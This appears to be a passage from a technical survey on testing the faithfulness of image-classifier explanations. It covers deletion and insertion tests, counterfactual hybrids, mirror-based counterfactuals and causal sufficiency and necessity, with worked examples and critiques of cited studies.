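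*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much deletion and insertion results depend on what replaces the removed pixels. It ran deletion for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the pixels with noise, a single value, local averages, shuffled pixels and other substitutes. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. The insertion ranking was steadier, but for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score came from images whose features in the network were far from those of realistic images, so the highest-scoring maps were those that most quickly brought the image's features close to realistic ones.

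Picard and colleagues prove that the problem exists even for a linear classifier. If the deletion test replaces pixels with zeros, IG and the gradient multiplied by the input get the best possible score. If it adds uniform noise to them, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best possible score. For example, let $f=2x_1+3x_2$ for an image with two pixels, $(0.9,\,0.1)$. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by 1.8 for the first pixel and 0.3 for the second, so the first looks more important. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the score by 1.0 and 1.5 on average, so the second looks more important. Both orders are correct, because the two tests measure the effects of different changes.

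None of the fillings tested both removed information well and kept the images realistic. For most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when the filling covered the whole image. The study's own proposed filling, an image optimised so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero, improves this trade-off but does not eliminate it.

Poolpol and colleagues found an equally large effect on their MRI classifier, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. Attention masking excludes a patch from the transformer's computation, so its pixels don't have to be replaced with anything. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

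| Order of removal | Extreme black | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM is barely distinguishable from a random order when patches are replaced with a black far darker than anything in the scans, but it beats a random order by 0.176 when attention masking is used instead. A researcher who tried only black patches would have concluded that all of these maps were of little use. The result comes from one classifier, which was right on only 57% of the test scans, and attention masking is not available for convolutional networks.

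A map can also get a high score for the wrong reasons. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) searched directly for the pixel order with the best insertion score. The search outscored every other method, but its maps were fragmented and noisy. It could also make the classifier predict the target class from a completely black image, presumably because the classifier responded to the pattern of the mask itself.

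They then checked whether the high scores depended on the features behind the original prediction. For each photograph, they switched off channels in a late layer of the network, one at a time, until the probability of the class had fallen by half. With the same channels off, they ran insertion again and computed

$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

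On convolutional networks, $\rho$ was about 0.79 to 0.82 for the optimised maps, so the partly restored images lost only about a fifth of their score without the original channels. The full photograph loses at least half of its probability without them, so the classifier must have recognised the partly restored images largely by other features. When Zhang and McMillan blocked updates that moved the network's activations away from their values on the original photograph, the maps became coherent and again depended on the original channels.

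*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, so the method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another. It recommends reporting several measures and where they disagree. It is also necessary to state whether a higher or lower score is better. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, so a higher deletion score is better there.

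### Retraining the classifier or scrambling its weights

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) tests an attribution method by removing the pixels it ranks highest from every image in the dataset, training a new classifier on the altered images, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Because the new classifier was trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the removed pixels held useful information than it would be without retraining. "A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" reports that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings in this test.

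ROAR removes the marked pixels and trains a new classifier, so it doesn't test the one that produced the map. Suppose two signs of a disease always occur together and the original classifier uses only one of them. A faithful map marks that sign, and ROAR removes it from every scan. The new classifier learns to use the other sign and is just as accurate, so the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR shows whether the marked pixels hold information that the rest of the image lacks. Even then, the new classifier may infer the class from the shape of the removed region, such as the outline of a bird.

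The weight-randomisation check replaces the classifier's learned weights with random ones, usually layer by layer, and computes the map again. It needs no masked images. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the classifier learned and may be little more than an outline of the objects. *READ* (2026) includes two controls, a map that always marks the centre and a random map. Neither changes when the weights do, so both fail the check.

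Passing the weight-scrambling check proves much less than failing it, because a gradient map with its pixels shuffled into a fixed wrong order would also change with the weights. The check is still useful because it can test every part of an explanation, including the counterfactual. Geiger and colleagues' diffusion model doesn't use the classifier, so scrambling the classifier's weights wouldn't change the model's healthy version of a scan or the difference map. It would change only the IG map computed from the scan and its healthy version.

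### Copying pixels between an image and its counterfactual

A counterfactual can also supply values for the removed pixels. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues replace pixels with the corresponding pixels of a realistic image from another class, so the test image contains no blank patches.

Their counterfactuals come from cycle-GANs, which learn to translate images of one class into another and back. They trained one for each pair of classes, independently of the classifier. They kept a translated image only if the classifier gave it a score of at least 0.8 for the new class.

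Next, they adapted existing attribution methods to use the counterfactual as the reference. For IG, this means the counterfactual baseline described earlier. DeepLIFT compares the activation of each neuron with its activation on a reference image, so it needs only a new reference. Grad-CAM has no reference, so they built one in. If $x_R$ is the real image, $x_C$ the counterfactual and $A^k$ the feature maps, the new map is

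$$\Big|\sum_k g^k\,\big(A^k(x_C)-A^k(x_R)\big)\Big|$$

where $g^k$ is the gradient of the new class's score with respect to feature map $k$, computed at the counterfactual.

The test copies the highest-scoring pixels of the real image into the counterfactual. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on those pixels and 0 elsewhere, the hybrid image is

$$x_H = m\odot x_R+(1-m)\odot x_C$$

The test measures how much higher the classifier scores the original class on the hybrid than on the counterfactual. Repeating this with increasingly large masks gives a curve, and the area under it is the DAC score. A high DAC score means that a small part of the real image is enough to bring back the original class.

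Suppose that at mask sizes of 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 1, the class score rises by 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The area consists of three trapezoids:

$$0.05\cdot\frac{0+0.6}{2}+0.15\cdot\frac{0.6+0.8}{2}+0.8\cdot\frac{0.8+0.9}{2}=0.015+0.105+0.68=0.80$$

A mask of size 1 restores the whole real image, so every map ends at the same rise of 0.9, and the maps differ only in how early that rise comes.

Eckstein and colleagues used three kinds of images:

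- **MNIST**, the handwritten digits.
- **Synapses**, electron microscope images of contacts between nerve cells in fruit flies. The classes are six neurotransmitters, the chemicals that the synapses release. A network can tell them apart, but human experts can't.
- **Disc**, artificial images of simple shapes, in two versions. In Disc-A the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even, and in Disc-B on which of three shapes is missing.

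The table gives the DAC scores for a VGG network.

| Map | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| IG, counterfactual as reference | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT, ordinary | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT, counterfactual as reference | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Grad-CAM, counterfactual as reference | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
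| Plain difference map | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Every method improved when it used the counterfactual. But the plain difference map, which involves no gradients, did as well as IG with the counterfactual on every dataset except Synapses. So for digits and simple shapes, most of the improvement comes from having the pair of images. Eckstein and colleagues explain that the cycle-GANs change little in such simple pictures beyond what distinguishes the classes. The study's best evidence for combining the two kinds of explanation comes from Synapses, where adding gradients raised the score from 0.63 to as much as 0.79. Gradients can help there because a generator may also alter brightness or texture that the classifier ignores.

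The results for a second network, a ResNet, were similar on MNIST and Disc-B, but on MNIST the new version of Grad-CAM scored 0.44, slightly below a random map at 0.46.

### Weaknesses of the hybrid test

The comparison with counterfactual-based maps is slightly unfair to ordinary maps. Copying a pixel that has the same value in both images changes nothing, and IG with a counterfactual baseline never marks such a pixel. An ordinary map may correctly mark such pixels, for instance on a polyp that the counterfactual leaves in place, but these pixels use up part of its mask without any gain. The low scores of the ordinary maps therefore show that they are worse at explaining the difference between two particular images, but don't prove that they misdescribe the classifier.

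Setting the ordinary maps to zero wherever the two images match would make the comparison fairer. For a stricter comparison, one could compute the map from one generator's counterfactual and build the hybrids with a different generator's.

Hybrids also have seams, where a patch of the real image may not line up with its generated surroundings, and the classifier could react to these edges. Eckstein and colleagues close small gaps in the mask and blur its outline by 11 pixels. This softens the seams but makes the mask less precise, especially if they used the same setting for MNIST digits, which are only 28 pixels wide. To measure the effect of the seams, one could paste in a patch of the same shape from another image of the counterfactual's class. This patch would also have seams but shouldn't bring back the original class, so any rise in that class's score would be evidence that the test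 is unreliable.

The test can't detect a shortcut that the generator leaves unchanged, so an attribution map gets no credit for marking it. The threshold of 0.8 also removes every image that the generator failed to translate, which Eckstein and colleagues warn may bias the results. GANs sometimes learn only a few of the forms that a class can take, so features of the other forms may never appear. Training the cycle-GANs took about 320 days of computing on a single graphics card, and the number of class pairs grows with the square of the number of classes.

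Eckstein and colleagues later applied the procedure to biology in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*. For each pair of images, they found the smallest patch that flips the class when exchanged. They then sorted the pairs by patch size and inspected them for visible differences.

Funke Lab's *QuAC* (December 2024, first author Adjavon) is a newer version of the method. It replaces the cycle-GANs with a StarGAN and copies generated pixels into the real image instead of the reverse, so the final counterfactual is a hybrid that is mostly real. In an example from Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?*, the generator had needlessly redrawn a cell membrane, and the mask left that change out. The method tries 100 thresholds for each attribution map and keeps the hybrid with the best score, which rewards a small mask and a large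 effect on the classifier. That score is therefore high partly because it is the best of many attempts. A fresh test, for instance with a second generator, would be more convincing.

The method produced an explanation for an apparent mistake. The classifier overwhelmingly labelled the synapses of the fly's Kenyon cells as dopamine, although biologists know that these cells release acetylcholine. The team looked at 100 high-scoring counterfactuals that changed the label to acetylcholine. Several of the features that changed, such as the length of the gap between the cells, also distinguish the two transmitters where the classifier is right. The classifier therefore seems to have applied its usual criteria to cells that really do look unusual, which the correct label alone could not have shown.

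### Why a changed label is not enough for a counterfactual

A flipped label shows only that the classifier's output changed, and adversarial examples can flip the label with tiny changes to the image. A generator could also flip it by replacing every photograph with the same typical member of the target class. This would achieve a perfect flip rate, but the images would not show where the classifier's decision boundary lies relative to a particular photograph.

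Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, start from the classifier's own decision boundary. Their method, Mirror-CFE, works with the list of features $z$ that the network computes just before its output layer. For two classes, the boundary in this feature space is flat, with the equation $w\cdot z+b=0$. The method treats it as a mirror and moves the image's features $z_s$ straight towards their reflection:

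$$z_k = z_s-2k\,\frac{w\cdot z_s+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

At $k=0.5$ the features reach the boundary, and at $k=1$ they reach their reflection across it, where the two classes have swapped probabilities. Points just before the boundary give semifactuals, and points beyond it give counterfactuals. The printed formula divides by $\lVert w\rVert$ only once, which is wrong unless $w$ has length one.

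The classifier's confidence at each step is therefore known before any image exists. If the target class starts with a probability of 0.12, it should have 0.50 at $k=0.5$, 0.73 at $k=0.75$ and 0.88 at $k=1$. A generator $G$ then draws an image for each $z_k$, and the classifier processes that image. With $F$ for the classifier's feature layers and $\sigma$ for its output layer, Chowdhury and colleagues measure faithfulness in two ways:

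$$\lVert z_k-F(G(z_k))\rVert, \qquad |\sigma(z_k)-\sigma(F(G(z_k)))|$$

These are the distance between the intended and actual features, and the gap between the intended and actual confidence.

| | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| Confidence gap | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.015 |

If the intended features give a probability of 0.73, the classifier typically assigns the generated image a probability between about 0.71 and 0.75. Matching the intended probability is a much stricter requirement than flipping the predicted class, and it would expose a generator that always overshoots the decision boundary. But Chowdhury and colleagues report these numbers only for Mirror-CFE, because the other methods don't specify intended features, so there is nothing to compare them with. They also trained the generator to keep the feature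 distance small and the class probabilities close to the intended ones, so the low values show mainly that the training worked.

An adversarial example could score perfectly on both measures, because they depend only on the classifier's response, not on whether a person can see the change. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore add a blur test. Blurring should destroy an almost invisible pattern but leave a real change intact, so a large fall in the flip rate suggests that the counterfactuals are adversarial examples. The table gives flip rates before and after blurring. PGD is a standard adversarial attack, and C3LT is an earlier counterfactual method that uses a generator.

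| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% → 74% | 100% → 88% | 99% → 99% |
| C3LT | 100% → 79% | 100% → 87% | 99% → 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, just past the boundary | 100% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 99% → 99% |
| Mirror-CFE, at the reflection | 100% → 99% | 99% → 96% | 99% → 98% |

Mirror-CFE's label flips withstand blurring best on images of digits and clothing. On photographs of faces, where the task was to open or close the mouth, it flipped fewer labels than C3LT (94% versus 100%), but more of its flips remained after blurring (87 to 89% versus 81%).

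Surviving the blur test is no evidence of a visible change, because all of the adversarial attack's flips on the blood-cell images survived it. Chowdhury and colleagues describe Mirror-CFE's blood-cell example just past the boundary as adversarial, along with two of their three clothing examples, although nearly all such images pass the test. The examples become convincing only nearer the reflection, where the classifier is much more confident. An explanation set that pairs a semifactual with the nearest counterfactual would therefore use the images that look least trustworthy.

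Counterfactual images can also be checked with other classifiers. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* used three classifiers built on different pretrained networks to score counterfactual images of colorectal tumours. All three classifiers' predictions shifted in the intended direction, which the paper presents as support for the edits. This agreement makes it unlikely that the edits are adversarial, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to the original classifier. If only the original classifier had learned a shortcut, a faithful counterfactual would change that shortcut, and the other three classifiers' predictions would not shift.

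## Checking what the explanation shows about causes

Suppose a classifier correctly reports a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. A doctor might want to know what in the image caused that prediction, or what caused the lung to collapse. An explanation of the classifier can only help with the first question. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, point out that the image always causes the prediction but rarely causes the attribute being predicted. In this example, the collapsed lung caused the dark area on the X-ray.

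Anyone who can run the classifier can test what affects its output by changing part of an image, keeping the rest fixed and checking the result. These tests provide no information about the patient, because editing an X-ray image doesn't change the patient's lungs. Conclusions about the patient require a causal model of how the image arose, including which conditions darken an X-ray and what else could do so. Vats and colleagues write that their explanations can reveal causal relationships between image content and the outcome. This claim is therefore reasonable only if "outcome" means the classifier's output.

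### Sufficient and necessary features

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal and Tan (2020) use the theory of actual causation, which deals with the causes of a particular event. In their example, a model has three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if $0.4a+0.1b+0.1c$ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. All three features are 1, so the sum is 0.6 and the output is 1.

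| Features changed to 0 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1 |
| $a$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $c$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.4 | 0 |

A feature is necessary if changing it alone changes the output. Only $a$ is necessary by itself, but $b$ and $c$ are jointly necessary. A set of features is sufficient if keeping it fixed guarantees the output, however the other features change. No single feature is sufficient, because even $a$ contributes only 0.4. The smallest sufficient sets are $a$ with $b$, and $a$ with $c$.

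Changing one feature at a time would suggest that $b$ and $c$ don't matter. The theory of actual causation still counts $b$ as a cause, because the output would depend on $b$ if $c$ were 0.

Few features of a real model are necessary or sufficient in every situation, so Mothilal and Tan measure how often they are. In the example, suppose all eight combinations of the features are equally likely. A feature's degree of sufficiency is then how often setting it to 1 gives an output of 1, which is 75% for $a$ and 50% for $b$. Its degree of necessity is how often changing it changes the output, among the cases where the feature and the output are both 1. This is 100% for $a$ and 50% for $b$. Mothilal and Tan argue that counterfactuals mainly capture necessity, and that the attribution methods SHAP and LIME mainly capture sufficiency. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on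 altered copies of the input.

They also turn counterfactuals into attributions by generating several for the same input and scoring each feature by the fraction in which it changes. If three of four counterfactuals change a person's income and one changes their age, income scores 0.75 and age 0.25. They average these scores over sets of one to eight counterfactuals. They generate the counterfactuals either with Wachter and colleagues' search, restarted from random points, or with DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals that differ from each other.

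The same generators can test whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient. For necessity, Mothilal and Tan let a generator change only one top-ranked feature and counted how many distinct counterfactuals it found. For sufficiency, they kept that feature fixed and let the generator change all the others. They used 200 inputs from each of three tabular datasets on income and credit.

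On German-Credit, which has 20 features, changing one of the top three features produced fewer than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often less than 30%, while changing the 17 other features together produced almost all of them. Keeping a top feature fixed made almost no difference on German-Credit or on the income dataset, so none of these features was close to sufficient. The third dataset, LendingClub, includes a loan grade that the lender assigns from credit scores and other information. Changing this grade was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual, but its sufficiency was below 20% when DiCE made the counterfactuals.

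Mothilal and Tan conclude that top-ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. The evidence on necessity is weaker than it looks because they compared one feature with 17. They also asked for up to eight distinct counterfactuals, and a yes-or-no feature can provide only one. Changing the top three features together worked better but did not always succeed. Comparing the top three with three randomly chosen features would have been fairer.

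The attributions from counterfactuals also differed from the usual ones. On German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most often for 98% of the inputs ranked only 13th and 18th under LIME. This is another reason an attribution map and a counterfactual may barely overlap even if both are right, since the map may mark evidence that is nearly sufficient for the prediction while the counterfactual changes something else that is necessary.

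### Sufficient, necessary and complete pixel sets

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines the same ideas for pixels. Let $c(x)$ be the class of image $x$. For a set of pixels $S$, let $\bar S$ be the set of all other pixels, and let $x_S$ be the image with the pixels in $\bar S$ masked.

- $S$ is **sufficient** if $c(x_S)=c(x)$.
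- $S$ is **necessary** if $c(x_{\bar S})\neq c(x)$.
- $S$ is **complete** if it is both.

In each case $S$ must also be minimal, so no smaller set inside it may have the same property.

These definitions don't account for the classifier's confidence, so a sufficient set can be misleading. In one example, a network labels a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60. A small sufficient set produces the same label with a confidence of only 0.04, which is enough because every other class scores even lower. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user require a minimum share of the original confidence. A complete set for the washbasin gives a confidence of 0.757, higher than for the whole photograph. Masking that set changes the label to "toilet seat". Matching the original confidence of 0.60 requires 82% of the image, because many pixels that lower the confidence have to be included.

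Their ladybug example shows that a sufficient set of pixels may produce the label only while all other pixels are masked. A few pixels are enough for the label "ladybug", but adding 10 or 20 more from the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changes it to "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, the label is "ladybug" again. The classifier is therefore not monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the original image can remove the original label. As a result, a sufficient set and a necessary set may have no pixels in common, which is impossible for a monotonic classifier. Pixels that are sufficient in one patient's scan may also not be sufficient in another's, which is a problem for medical counterfactuals built from such pixels.

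Logic-based explanations avoid this problem with a stricter definition. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Kelly and Chockler prove that a sufficient set is equivalent to an abductive explanation if it has to work for every possible content of the remaining pixels. The ladybug's sufficient set only had to work when a blank mask replaced the remaining pixels, so it isn't an abductive explanation.

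Logic also provides contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can be given new values to change the prediction. In the earlier example of the volcano by the sea, the shore meets this condition because a new shore changed the label to "seashore". The shore may not be necessary in Kelly and Chockler's sense, since masking it could leave the label as "volcano". RCSB supports only contrastive causal claims.

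### Finding the pixel sets

Testing every set of pixels is impossible, so Kelly and Chockler approximate. They rank the pixels with ReX, a tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe in detail. ReX works as follows:

1. Divide the image into four rectangles at random and run the classifier with every combination of them masked.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility of one divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination that includes it. If two rectangles are sufficient only together, each gets 0.5.
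3. Divide the rectangles with high responsibility again and repeat until they contain only a few pixels.
4. Start again with other random divisions, 20 by default, and average the results.

Kelly and Chockler then reveal the pixels on a blank image in order of rank, while masking the same pixels in the original. They stop when the classifier gives the first image the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the second. The revealed pixels form an approximately complete set. The procedure needs only the classifier's outputs and takes about 6 seconds per image for a ResNet50. However, it checks only one sequence of masked images, so the sets it finds lack the guarantee of an abductive explanation.

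The ranking can come from any attribution method, so the procedure can also test an existing map. Kelly and Chockler tested LIME and Grad-CAM maps this way on three networks and three sets of photographs. The table shows the average share of the image needed.

| Ranking | To produce the label | To match the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 4% | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin-T | 59% |

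Small sets indicate a precise ranking, and by this standard Grad-CAM works well on ResNet50, a convolutional network, but badly on Swin-T, a transformer. More surprisingly, reproducing the classifier's confidence takes more than half of the image, whichever method ranks the pixels (right-hand column). A map that highlights 4% of an image may therefore show enough to produce the label without showing everything that influenced the score.

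Among the networks, ResNet50 generally needed the fewest pixels for both sufficient and complete sets, while MobileNet needed many more for a sufficient set. These differences reflect how the networks respond to masked photographs, and they may use unmasked photographs differently.

All of these results depend on the mask. Kelly and Chockler set masked pixels to zero in their experiments, and a different value could give different sets. If the classifier gives the fully masked image the same label as the original, the sufficient set is empty. Their definitions also allow a second image to serve as the mask. Using the counterfactual as the mask would give hybrids like those of Eckstein and colleagues, and a sufficient set would then contain the pixels that restore the original class.

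The method also treats pixels as causally independent, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. Chockler and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that covering one part of a photograph doesn't alter the pixels elsewhere. If someone walks in front of a bus, the visible parts of the bus stay the same. The argument is sound for experiments on the classifier, which accepts any array of pixels, but it doesn't apply to changes in the scene itself. An enlarged heart, for example, changes many parts of an X-ray at once.

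### Separate maps for necessity and sufficiency

Xuan, Deng and colleagues, in *SUNY*, produce two heat maps for each prediction, one for necessity and one for sufficiency. They start from a convolutional network's internal feature maps, enlarge each one to the size of the image, and use it as a soft mask. If $p$ is the probability of the class, the scores for a group $F$ of feature maps are

$$E_N(F)=\frac{p(\text{image})-p(\text{image without }F)}{p(\text{image})}, \qquad E_S(F)=\frac{p(\text{only }F)}{p(\text{image})}$$

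SUNY keeps the highest-scoring feature maps, estimates their Shapley values, and adds the maps together using those values as weights.

For photographs of two species of kingfisher, the sufficiency heat maps highlight the head and neck, which look alike in both species, while the necessity heat maps highlight the belly, whose colour distinguishes them. In one photograph of a belted kingfisher, the red part of the belly is prominent, and the network mistakes the bird for a ringed kingfisher. The maps suggest why it recognised a kingfisher but chose the wrong species.

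On the deletion and insertion tests, SUNY scored best in 10 of 12 comparisons with seven other methods, mostly by small margins. For all six combinations of network and dataset, SUNY's necessity map did better than its sufficiency map on deletion and worse on insertion. This makes sense because deletion tests the network without the marked pixels, and insertion tests it with little besides them.

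This pattern fits the diseased leaves on which Grad-CAM did well at insertion but badly at deletion. If a leaf has two diseased patches and either is enough for the label, each patch has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.

### Several sufficient causes at once

Philosophers call an event overdetermined if it has two or more causes that would each have been enough, like a window hit by two rocks at once. In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) look for such cases in chest X-rays showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Their method, CLEAR Image, uses a GAN to make a healthy version of the X-ray and divides both images into the same segments. It then replaces up to four segments at a time with healthy ones and runs the classifier on each hybrid. In one example, replacing either of two segments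 alone leaves the disease probability unchanged, but replacing both lowers it to 0.43.

CLEAR Image then fits a logistic regression to the hybrids. Each segment has a variable $s_i$ that is 1 if the segment comes from the patient's X-ray and 0 if it comes from the healthy version:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}, \qquad w=w_0+\sum_i w_i s_i$$

In another example, $w_0=-4.9$, so the fully healthy version has a disease probability of about 0.01. Segment 9 has a weight of 11.7, so restoring only this segment raises $w$ to 6.8 and the probability to 0.999. Restoring only segment 11 also raises the probability above 0.99, so the prediction is overdetermined. An ordinary linear equation, as in LIME, can't represent this case, because if each segment alone added 0.99 to the probability, both together would raise it to almost 2.

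By this method, 17% of the X-rays were overdetermined. The figure comes from the regression equation, which White and colleagues fitted to hybrids with at most four segments replaced. Showing that one segment is sufficient means replacing all the others, which is at least 10 segments in these X-rays, so the equation has to extrapolate. Running the classifier on each hybrid that keeps a single segment would check the result directly and take only one query per segment.

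White and colleagues also report how many segments it took to change the label to "healthy". One was enough for 17% of the X-rays, but 30% needed two, 24% three and 24% four. Counterfactuals can therefore show combinations of evidence that a list of individual scores would miss. However, these results depend on how the method divides the image, since splitting one patch of fluid into two segments may make a single cause look like a combination.

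### Attributes that change together

Masks and segments show where the evidence is, but people usually think in terms of attributes such as age and hair colour. Moving along one direction in a generator's latent space may change both. Whether this is a mistake depends on the intended change. Ageing a person should sometimes turn their hair grey, but dyeing their hair grey should not make them older. The correlation between age and grey hair is symmetric, so it can't be used to distinguish these two edits.

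Bjøru and colleagues distinguish them by adding a causal model of the attributes. In their model of face photographs, age affects grey hair and glasses, but neither affects age. A user chooses an attribute to change, and the model calculates how likely each combination of the attributes that depend on it would then be for this person. A StarGAN makes an image for each combination, and the classifier labels it. The probability of sufficiency is

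$$P=\sum_d P(d\mid \text{change},\text{ original attributes})\cdot \mathbf 1\big[h(x_d)=y'\big]$$

Here $d$ is a combination of the dependent attributes, $x_d$ is the image made for that combination, $h$ is the classifier, and $y'$ is the new label. The last factor is 1 if $h$ gives $x_d$ the label $y'$ and 0 otherwise.

For one woman labelled "young", the classifier gives the same label to an older version of her face without grey hair or glasses. It labels her "old" once the generator adds grey hair, glasses or both. The probability of sufficiency is therefore the causal model's probability that ageing would have given her at least one of them, which is 0.121. If the attributes were independent, ageing would change neither her hair nor her glasses, and the probability would be zero.

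This number depends on the population as well as the classifier. Few of the celebrities in the training photographs have grey hair, and according to the causal model about three quarters of people never will. If grey hair were more common in the population, the same classifier and photograph would give a higher probability. The labels of the separate images don't depend on these frequencies, so they are more useful to someone who only wants to know how the classifier works.

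Changing one attribute at a time shows whether that attribute affects the label, which Goldwasser and Hooker's attribute scores left open. Among people labelled "young" who did not already have the attribute, adding grey hair changed 31.8% of the labels and adding glasses changed 0.2%. This classifier apparently relies on hair colour and hardly at all on glasses. Adding grey hair changed 58.0% of the labels for men and 18.1% for women, a difference worth investigating for bias.

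Bjøru and colleagues compare their explanations with Grad-CAM maps for three people. The maps highlight a man's chin and the area around the women's eyes, but don't show what about these areas looked young. Bjøru and colleagues also compare their scores for an attractiveness classifier with TCAV scores. TCAV reports the share of images for which a small step in the direction of a concept, inside the network, would raise the class score.

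| Change, for young women labelled "not attractive" | Probability of sufficiency | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Arched eyebrows added | 0.034 | 0.995 |
| Big nose removed | 0.574 | 0.745 |

They suggest that TCAV's score for arched eyebrows may reflect other attributes correlated with them. A simpler explanation is that the methods measure different things. A small step towards arched eyebrows could raise the score in 99.5% of images and still be enough to change the label in only 3.4%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that either score is wrong. (The TCAV scores also include women who aren't labelled "young", so the groups are not quite the same.)

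The framework has several weak points, most of which Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge. They used a language model to help decide which attributes cause which, and they treated age and gender as independent, although they are correlated in the data. The observed frequencies also don't fully determine the causal model. For the woman in the example, models that fit the data equally well give probabilities between 0.121 and 0.138, but for rare combinations of attributes the range can be as wide as 0 to 1. The generator also treats age as either young or old, so changing only the hair of someone near the boundary may change their apparent age too. A change caused by age would then be attributed to hair. Regenerating images without changing any attribute would show how often the generator flips the label by itself.

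### Keeping spurious features fixed

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to stop a counterfactual from changing features that are only correlated with the class. They argue, for example, that for a classifier that decides whether a car should stop or go, changing a traffic sign's message is informative but changing its shape is not.

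Their method, CECAS, uses a variational autoencoder to split the classifier's internal features into a part that influences the true label and a supposedly independent, spurious part. A second classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone. The search then takes adversarial gradient steps towards the new class, passing each image through a diffusion model to remove noise. A penalty discourages any step that changes the second classifier's prediction:

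$$\min_{x'}\; L\big(F(x'),y'\big)+\alpha L_S(z,z')$$

$F$ is the diffusion model followed by the classifier being explained, and $y'$ is the new class. $z$ and $z'$ are the second classifier's outputs for the original and changed images, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Finally, CECAS restores most of the unchanged areas from the original photograph.

The table compares it with two earlier methods on photographs of faces. "Side effects" is the average number of other attributes that changed, so lower is better.

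| Method | Smile, flip rate | Smile, side effects | Age, flip rate | Age, side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 90.00% | 2.52 | 94.55% | 4.00 |
| ACE | 77.50% | 2.76 | 63.45% | 5.73 |
| CECAS | 97.85% | 2.42 | 96.15% | 5.33 |

CECAS had the highest flip rate on both tasks. On side effects, which are the more direct test of its purpose, it was only slightly better than DiME for smiles and clearly worse for age.

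The flip rate fell as Qiao and colleagues increased the penalty. They conclude that many flips at lower penalties relied on spurious shortcuts. This is plausible, but almost any extra constraint makes the label harder to change. Penalising changes to randomly chosen features by the same amount would show how much of the fall is due to shortcuts.

A more basic problem with using CECAS to explain a classifier is that it can hide the classifier's reliance on spurious features. If a classifier detects disease from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, the label is spurious as evidence of disease, but it does cause the output. A counterfactual made with a successful penalty would leave the label unchanged and so hide the fault. Qiao and colleagues accept that classifiers may rely on spurious features, but consider changes to those features unhelpful.

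When ACE makes women look older, it sometimes adds dark patches to their chins, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the correlation between beards and age in men. The patches don't show how women age, but they may show that the classifier treats a dark chin as a sign of age. The penalty might hide such shortcuts, so a developer looking for them should run the search without it first, then with it, and compare the results.

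### How hard it is to find the best explanation

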